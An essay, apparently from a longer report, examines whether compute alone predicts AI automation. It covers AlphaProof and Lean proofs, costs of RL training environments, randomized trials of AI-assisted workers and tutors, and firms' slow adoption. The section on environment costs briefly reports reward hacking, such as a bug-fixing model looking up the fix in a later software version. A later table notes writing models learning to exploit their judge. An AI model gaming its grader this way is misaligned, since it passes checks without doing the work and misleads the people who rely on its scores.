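*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way. AlphaProof reads the current state of a proof and proposes a "tactic", a small program that carries out one step. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state. AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. Before this trial and error began, DeepMind had trained it on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from proofs people wrote for Mathlib, Lean's main library.

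AlphaProof then needed problems to train on, and people had written relatively few in Lean. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even bad translations were useful, because they were precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, the system generated variants of the problem and trained on those. This solved another 15 percent of the problems on two difficult benchmarks, on top of those solved by a long search. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof matched a silver medallist's score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

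Two years later, AI was writing far larger proofs in Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, ahead of the blog author's own effort. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checking program checked all of it in under 28 minutes.

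Even in mathematics, compute was not enough on its own. AlphaProof started from a million existing problems and a human-built library. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but experts had to check that the statement in Mathlib correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also does not score whether a proof is illuminating. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Claim 3 therefore fits proving a given statement better than deciding which statements are worth proving.

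### What practice costs in other work

Outside mathematics, somebody usually has to build the environment. More than 35 companies now sell them, according to SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain collected these prices, along with an estimate of the compute that developers spend on each task:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One training task with a grader | $200–$2,000 |
| A copy of a website to practise on | About $20,000 |
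| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Compute used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The compute figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025). They assume that an attempt produces 500,000 tokens (word fragments) at $15 per million, so each attempt costs $7.50. At 64 attempts per training run, the task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. They argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer who saves money by using badly made tasks wastes the compute used to train on them. Their company sells training tasks, so they have an interest in that conclusion. A post on Redwood Research's blog estimated the compute cost of a hard software task at only $10 to $1,000, though a reader thought this was 10 to 100 times too low.

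The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion buys 500,000 tasks, or about 27 for each of the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET. However, Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to making more environments. Models find ways to earn a high score without doing the work (reward hacking). For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the software. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision, and suppliers struggle to manage enough people who can do it well.

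The cost of environments also gives developers a reason to start with the most valuable work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Total pay is therefore about nine times higher in software. If developers build coding environments first for that reason, coding could be automated before writing even if writing needed less compute, which would contradict claim 2.

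### Work that takes time or taste to judge

A manager who reorganises a department may wait two years for the results, and even then can't easily separate the effect of the reorganisation from that of a good market. Nobody can make the same decision 64 times in the same firm and compare the outcomes. Long research projects have a similar problem. A simulated company could provide quick scores, but a model trained in it would learn what works in the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong about real companies.

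Developers can split long tasks into parts that are easier to score. A year of research, for example, contains many calculations and pieces of code that a program can check. It is harder to judge whether the project was worth doing or when the researcher should have abandoned it.

Writing takes much less time to judge, but readers disagree about its quality and no program can resolve their disagreement. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. Recognising a good story is easier than writing one, and one possible remedy relies on this.

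In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of a small language model to judge stories written by the copy being trained. When the judge scored stories against a fixed list of criteria, the scores kept rising, but the stories soon stopped improving. The researchers then had it compare pairs of stories, and added a new criterion every 100 training steps, giving the newest one half the weight. After about 1,300 steps, the model trained this way beat the original in around 75 percent of comparisons, compared with 55 to 65 percent for the model trained on the fixed list. Human readers preferred the model trained with added criteria 70.5 percent of the time.

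This is evidence for claim 3, because the method used extra compute but no new data or human ratings. However, beating a small model at short fiction is an easy test. The judge also does not improve, so the method may stop working once the writer's improvements are too subtle for the judge to detect.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Developers would need fewer environments if practice on checkable tasks also made AI better at everything else. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised maths problems with automatically checked answers. Another practised open-ended conversation and was scored by a reward model, an AI trained to predict which answers people prefer.

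| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths with an automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on maths improved conversation a great deal, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. More of the same kind of training probably wouldn't close the gap. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3 percent on conversation. The reward model was trained on a large set of human preferences, an input the forecasting models leave out.

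The training method can also affect whether gains in one area carry over to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 models and found that most of those that did well at maths had not improved in other areas. They then trained one model on maths in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average on maths tests from 27.7 to 53.8 percent, and its average on tests that need little reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2 percent. Training it to imitate another model's worked solutions lowered its average on the tests that need little reasoning to 29 percent or less.

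These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and transfer may be stronger in the leading models. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. In one of his examples, cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and how far they lean. Few could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. The economist David Autor later argued that such tacit knowledge limits automation, because programmers can't write down rules that nobody can state.

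Machine learning avoids part of this problem by learning from examples instead of stated rules, but the examples have to exist. A general model may have been trained on thousands of pages about insurance, but none that explain why one insurer always phones a particular garage before paying a claim. A new employee learns this from colleagues, or by getting it wrong once.

Most AI models can't learn that way, because their weights stay fixed after training. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. On this view, a larger training run can't teach a model what people can learn only by working at a particular firm.

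Written notes can teach a model a lot, though. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Without retraining, the model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. A firm could likewise give a model its manuals, emails and past decisions.

An experienced worker can have read far more text than a model can read at once. A claims checker who handles 40 claims a day for five years sees about 50,000 of them. At 400 words each, that is 20 million words, about 27 times what fits in a model with a million-token limit. A search tool can find relevant files, and an AI agent can keep notes between sessions, but both methods can miss things that an experienced checker would remember.

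Recorded work can also capture knowledge that workers never explained. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer-support tool that had learned from past chats which replies led to good results, so nobody had to interview the best agents about what they did well. Newer agents who used the tool began to write more like the best agents.

A test at Epoch AI shows the present limits of written feedback. A staff writer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for Epoch's newsletter, giving it earlier articles as a style guide and then about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that the writer would rather have started again. Missing context was one cause, but so were weak data analysis and graphs, and newer models may do better. The writer expected AI to get better at learning from experience, and gave even odds that it would succeed at the task by late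 2028 or early 2029.

### Robots, laboratories and permission

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but robots have no similar archive of movements. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 750 million hours to read. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would need about 1,400 years to collect 750 million hours, although an hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading.

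Robots improve with more data, especially if it is varied. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks. Robots performed steadily better in unfamiliar places as the data covered more places and objects, but extra demonstrations with the same places and objects soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people collected enough data in an afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time in new places. Compute also matters, as Generalist AI found that its models with about 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

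Hardware sets a separate limit. If a robot's hand has no sense of touch, no amount of training will let it feel that a screw is loose. Real robots also have to practise in real time, and they wear out.

If each experiment on cells takes a week and depends on the last, a laboratory can complete only 52 in a year, however quickly an AI plans them. Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on each other. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly half a century. A developer with the same compute but without those structures could not have trained it.

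Automation is sometimes held back by a lack of permission. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. A developer can train an agent on a copy of an online shop, but the agent still needs access to the real one. Legal barriers count against claim 3 when they prevent training, and against claim 4 when they keep a trained system from operating, as with driverless taxis on California's freeways.

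### When compute can replace data

Forecasters who rely on compute can reply that compute can be used to generate data. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* suggests that training data could come from simulation, which takes little compute compared with running the model, or from self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself. AlphaProof's 80 million problems are a good example of using compute to generate data. Legged robots have also learned to walk in simulation and then walked on real ground.

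Davidson suggests replacing the effective FLOP gap with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data and environments. Some of the forces that increase compute, such as rising investment and help from AI, would then also increase data.

The effect on forecasts would depend on how much compute it takes to replace missing data. Suppose an insurer has a tenth of the past claims needed to train an AI, and 100 times more compute would make up for the shortage. At Epoch AI's growth rate for effective compute, the delay would be about two years, or about four if it took 10,000 times more compute. If compute can't replace the missing claims, the task can't be automated until enough claims have accumulated.

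Compute replaces data well when a program can both generate realistic new problems and score the answers correctly.

| Work | Can compute replace the missing data? |
|---|---|
| Proving a given statement in Lean | Yes, almost entirely |
| Software with thorough tests | Mostly, but people still have to judge design and close loopholes in the tests |
| Office work in standard software | Partly, after someone pays for realistic copies and graders |
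| Writing and advice | Partly, until the model learns to exploit the judge |
| Handling objects | Partly, where simulation is accurate and the robot has suitable hardware |
| Managing a firm or testing a drug | Very little, because the important results come from real people over months or years |

AI research, which matters most for Davidson's feedback loops, is closer to the top of this table than most work. Tests can score much of the code, and many experiments produce a number that a program can read, so developers can get more of this feedback by using more compute. But an experiment on the scale of the largest training runs can take months and is too expensive to repeat 64 times. Learning to choose those experiments is therefore much harder to speed up than learning to write their code.

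## Randomized trials of people working with AI

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a group that may use AI or one that may not, so the people who like AI best don't all end up in one group. Most trials keep a person in charge of the work in both groups, so they measure augmentation. They test half of claim 1, the forecasting models' assumption that AI adds nothing to a task until it can do all of it. A trial can show whether an AI that can't do the whole task still helps or gets in the way.

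### Experienced programmers

METR's first trial found that AI slowed people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

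In a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent. AI use was optional, so they probably often chose it when it slowed them down. The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting.

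In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

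Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

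Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5 percent on seven of them and by 80 percent on the other three. Across all ten, AI cuts the time by 27.5 percent. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 5 percent.

This matters for claim 1 because this kind of trial tends to leave out the tasks that AI comes closest to doing by itself, which are the ones nearest their thresholds, if they have thresholds. One programmer, for example, avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take 20 hours without it.

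METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, but it is unclear by how much. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such self-reports. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff, who presumably had that trial in mind, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work.

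### Customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI in a workplace, followed 5,172 support agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. The order was not randomized, so if managers gave the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway, the estimated effect would be too high.

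The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. Agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with it. The gain was about 30 percent for the least skilled and least experienced agents. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

Claim 1 could explain the average gain without any augmentation. If the AI wrote the whole reply in 13 percent of chats and was useless in the rest, agents would also resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. But then the best agents should have gained about as much as the beginners, unless they ignored the suggestions, as some of them may have. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time and the strongest fifth only 18 percent.

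Software outages provide better evidence against the all-or-nothing explanation. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. Part of the gain therefore came from what they had learned, and none of the forecasting models accounts for AI making people better at their own tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring. They note that the firm might eventually hire more beginners, or might look for an AI that replaces the agents altogether.

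### Consultants beyond the AI's limits

An AI below the threshold can make a negative contribution, although Claim 1 puts its contribution at zero. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 small tasks about developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the work, finished 25.1 percent faster and produced results that were 40 percent higher in quality.

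The researchers had also designed a task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, a business case that consultants could solve only by checking a spreadsheet against interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants got the right answer. In the two groups with AI, 60.0 and 70.6 percent did, averaging 19 percentage points lower. According to MIT Sloan, even highly skilled workers could not easily tell where GPT-4's abilities ended.

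Those were the limits of a 2023 model. AI agents can now run their own calculations on a spreadsheet and complete software tasks that take people many hours, so they may now be able to solve the same case. But people can lose accuracy in the same way on any task that AI seems able to do but that is slightly too hard for it.

### AI tutors

AI tutors raised students' scores in some trials, lowered them in others and had almost no effect in the rest. The trials report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of about 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

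The largest gains came where teachers built lessons around the AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned half of 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in all, to use Gemini in two lessons a week for eight weeks in late 2025. Teachers set the aims, put students in pairs with the AI and then led a discussion. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google was testing its own product, though it hired another organisation to write and run the exams.

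*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) randomly assigned grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise on Khan Academy over two school years, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available in one click. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Students wrote to Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and use did not detectably change after Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026. A companion experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), built the help into what happens after a mistake. Students then got more of their next attempts right, but the evidence that they remembered more later was weaker.

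In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland a tutor based on GPT-4o for the autumn of 2025. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all 2,379 students, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though the evidence for this difference was weaker.

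The tutor itself seems unlikely to have done this much damage. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement* that only about 15 percent of the students who had access ever used it. If all the harm came from use, those students' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD. Only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in the mode that guides students instead of giving them answers. With so few instructors, chance differences between them could also explain some of the result.

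A larger university trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design their own AI tools and randomly decided who would start a term later. The study covered 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.59).

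| Trial | How students met the AI | Effect on scores or grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it | +0.26 SD |
| 19 universities | Through tools their own instructor designed | +0.32 SD |
| Tennessee | As an optional chat during practice | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Maryland | As an optional chatbot on the course website | −0.37 SD in matching sections |

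The trials also differed in their students, exams and AI models, so how people used the AI may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, the pattern counts against claim 3, because a teacher's lesson plan seems to matter a great deal and a larger training run doesn't supply one.

Giving teachers AI help can harm their students too. In a randomized trial described by FutureEd, teachers got an AI assistant for tasks such as planning lessons. Their students felt less motivated, and the weaker teachers' students scored lower on final exams. The lead researcher suspected that teachers were handing over work they should have done themselves. Among support agents, by contrast, the weakest had gained the most from AI.

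### AI alone, people alone and both together

Augmentation would be a stage on the way to replacement if people at first improved on AI working alone and later stopped doing so. Suppose a person and an AI each judge whether an insurance claim contains an error, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person is right 80 percent of the time and decides which answer to keep when the two disagree.

| AI accuracy | Cases in which they disagree | How often the person must pick the right side for the pair to beat the better of the two |
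|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 73% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 98% | 21% | 92% |

A person and an AI can most easily do better together than alone when they are equally good. Once the AI is right 98 percent of the time, a person who settles 85 percent of the disagreements correctly makes the results worse. The AI's accuracy in this example never jumps, but there is still a point at which the insurer should stop letting the person overrule it.

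Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The average covers many kinds of decision and AI systems that are now old, so it doesn't show that people have nothing left to add.

*StudentBench* (2026) randomly gave students an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Gains with AI and human tutors were equivalent, defined as a difference of less than 0.25 SD. Oreopoulos and Low describe another trial, in which the share of topics students mastered was 4 percentage points higher when their human tutor received suggestions from an AI. Neither trial compared a human tutor using AI with the AI alone.

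Many other trials also leave out the AI-alone group, as the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography did. They can show that AI helps people, but not whether people still improve on what AI does alone. A direct test would randomly assign the same tasks to AI alone, people alone or both together, and repeat this with each new generation of models. If the advantage of working together kept shrinking, augmentation would be a temporary stage for those tasks.

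### Short trials, fixed jobs and old models

A trial usually adds AI to a job without changing the rest of the job. The consultants worked through tasks that the researchers had written, and METR's programmers picked tasks of two hours or less from their usual projects. If AI helps most when it takes over several neighbouring steps at once, as Demirer and colleagues argue, a trial that doesn't reorganize the steps won't measure most of the benefit. Nor can it show whether AI would replace workers, because both groups include people by design. Eight weeks in a classroom is also too short to show whether students come to depend on the tutor.

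AI models change while trials are being run and published. Google's trial switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro with three weeks to go. The Maryland trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and its results came out 29 months later, in October 2026. At Epoch AI's growth rate, effective compute would increase by about two and a half orders of magnitude in that time. On the rising part of *GATE*'s curve, that increase is enough to automate more than a third of all tasks.

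## How long firms take to put capable AI to use

Claim 4, that firms use AI soon after it becomes capable, depends on the deployment lag, which most of the forecasting models leave out. Suppose an AI system can already check insurance claims as well as an insurer's staff. The insurer still has to do several things before the AI checks its first real claim. The durations in this example are invented.

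| Stage | What happens at the insurer | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A manager learns that AI can now check claims, and believes it | 3 |
| Buying | The insurer compares suppliers, tests one and signs a contract | 6 |
| Connecting to systems | Programmers link the AI to policy records and payment software | 9 |
| Redesigning work | Managers decide who handles disputed claims, and retrain or move staff | 12 |
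| Legal approval | Lawyers and the regulator accept the new process | 6 |

If the stages happen one after another, the lag is three years. At Epoch AI's growth rate, effective compute grows about a thousandfold in that time, which is half the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the first and last thresholds in Davidson's model and *GATE*. A better AI model might shorten the connecting stage but would do little to speed up regulators.

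Some firms don't use AI for a task because automating it would lose them money, however long they had to adapt. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, Krass reports that MIT researchers estimated that the visual tasks worth automating with AI account for less than 4 percent of US labour compensation.

### Factories and electric motors

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known deployment lag in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

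A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. But an owner with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it, so the new layout spread largely as firms built new factories.

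Firms can access AI over networks they already have. An insurer can try a model the day it comes out, and the developer can later improve the model without the insurer replacing any equipment. This shortens the early stages of adoption much more than the redesign of work.

Old software can also slow firms' use of AI, much as old factories slowed electrification. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where programmers who took up AI produced 44 percent more code changes in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12 percent and could have been due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

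### How many firms use AI, and for how much

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent had, up from 17.3 percent in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use it most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to October 4:

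| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Longer comparisons are unreliable because the question has changed. It originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and under that wording the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and measured use jumped to about 18 percent. On October 19, 2026, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, which may cause another break in the series.

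If adoption follows an S-shaped curve at its pace since November 2025, half of US firms will use AI by around the end of 2028. This isn't directly comparable to electrification, which looks much slower, because David's figures are for the share of factory power that came from electric motors, whereas the Census counts any firm that uses AI at all. An insurer where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI checks every claim. If all firms were the same size and a quarter of them used AI for a tenth of their work, AI would be involved in 2.5 percent of all work.

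*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. They expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. In METR's formula, which treats every gain as full automation, this corresponds to AI taking over about 1.4 percent of tasks.

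Two thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to augment tasks, according to a Census research paper cited in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. The Census paper found that 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, or 32 percent when larger employers count for more.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that firms handed over whole tasks in 77 percent of the business traffic it sampled from its programming interface, which firms use to build Claude into their software. In its chat app, the share was about half. Firms that have finished connecting AI to their software therefore seem to delegate much more. But popularity doesn't necessarily mean heavy use at work. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reported about 700 million weekly users, but more than 70 percent of their messages were unrelated to work.

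### Jobs and wages

Few firms that use AI report that it has changed their staffing, which suggests that it is not taking over tasks quickly. In the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Tabarrok points out that the answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

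Danish data support the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to records of their pay and hours. They found no effect of chatbots on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

Young workers are the main exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, even after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline, and wages changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations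 where people use AI to automate work, which is consistent with AI replacing beginners.

The decline is harder to interpret because it began when few firms used AI to produce anything, and when technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic and interest rates were rising. AI may have caused more of the later decline than of the early decline.

Call centers are a good place to look for AI replacing workers, because customer service calls were Cotra's example in 2020 of work that AI might take over early. But AI that only helps agents could reduce employment there too. If every call center got the 15 percent productivity gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured, and the number of issues stayed the same, they would need 13 percent fewer agents. A smaller fall in employment could mean that many centers hadn't adopted such tools, or that cheaper service had led customers to ask for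 more of it.

### More code, but few more releases

Software firms adopt AI sooner than most, and they keep dated records of every change to their code. The company that He and colleagues studied was especially keen. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output of code changes within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. Announcing the goal had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and it doubled only after about nine months of use. The company reached its goal in the tenth month.

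| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes labelled as written by AI | Almost none | About 90% |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person commented on in review | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For the single task of writing a code change, this comes close to what claim 4 predicts. Within a year, AI went from writing almost none of the changes to writing nearly all of them, though developers still directed the work. Much better models came out in November 2025 and February 2026, so some of that year wasn't lag. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of practice. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent, after removing the effects of anything that affected the whole company in a given month.

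Human review then became the bottleneck. The number of code changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the company let AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage. He and colleagues regard the company as a near-best case.

Across the industry, much less of the extra coding has reached users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 percent. The total gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But developers with these tools started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, MIT Sloan reports. App stores gained a moderate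 number of new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision, so the gains in coding didn't fully carry through to output or employment.

A small rise in output is therefore weak evidence of slow AI adoption. Programmers' coding activity nearly tripled with AI, but releases rose only 30 percent because the remaining human tasks held back output, as the theory of complementary tasks predicts.

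Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks. If the elasticity between tasks were also 0.25, automating half of them could raise output at most 2.5-fold, compared with eightfold at Davidson's best guess for the elasticity. The estimate matters for Davidson's forecasts because AI research includes a lot of software work.

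### Whether agents can shorten the lag

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and diffusion, in which organisations change how they work. Better models can speed up the first two, but diffusion is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They also warn that adoption figures can overstate how much people use AI. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

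They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The example is partly about ability, because a tool that fails in real hospitals was never capable of the task. Some of what looks like slow deployment may be the time it takes to find out that a tool doesn't work.

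Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the opposing view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Today's models need a lot of custom work before a firm can use them, but a sufficiently capable agent could join a firm like a remote employee, reading its documents and using its existing software. Firms might skip the weaker systems and adopt the agent quickly, so AI's economic impact could jump even if its abilities improve smoothly.

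This argument is strongest for the connecting stage, which is largely software work. If an agent cut that stage from nine months to one, the insurer's lag would fall from 36 months to 28. If it also halved the time for redesigning work, the lag would be 22 months. For the lag to fall below a year, AI would also have to speed up managers' decisions and regulators' approval of them. A new insurer could save more time by designing its work around AI from the start, much as new factories did with electric motors, but it would still need a licence and customers.

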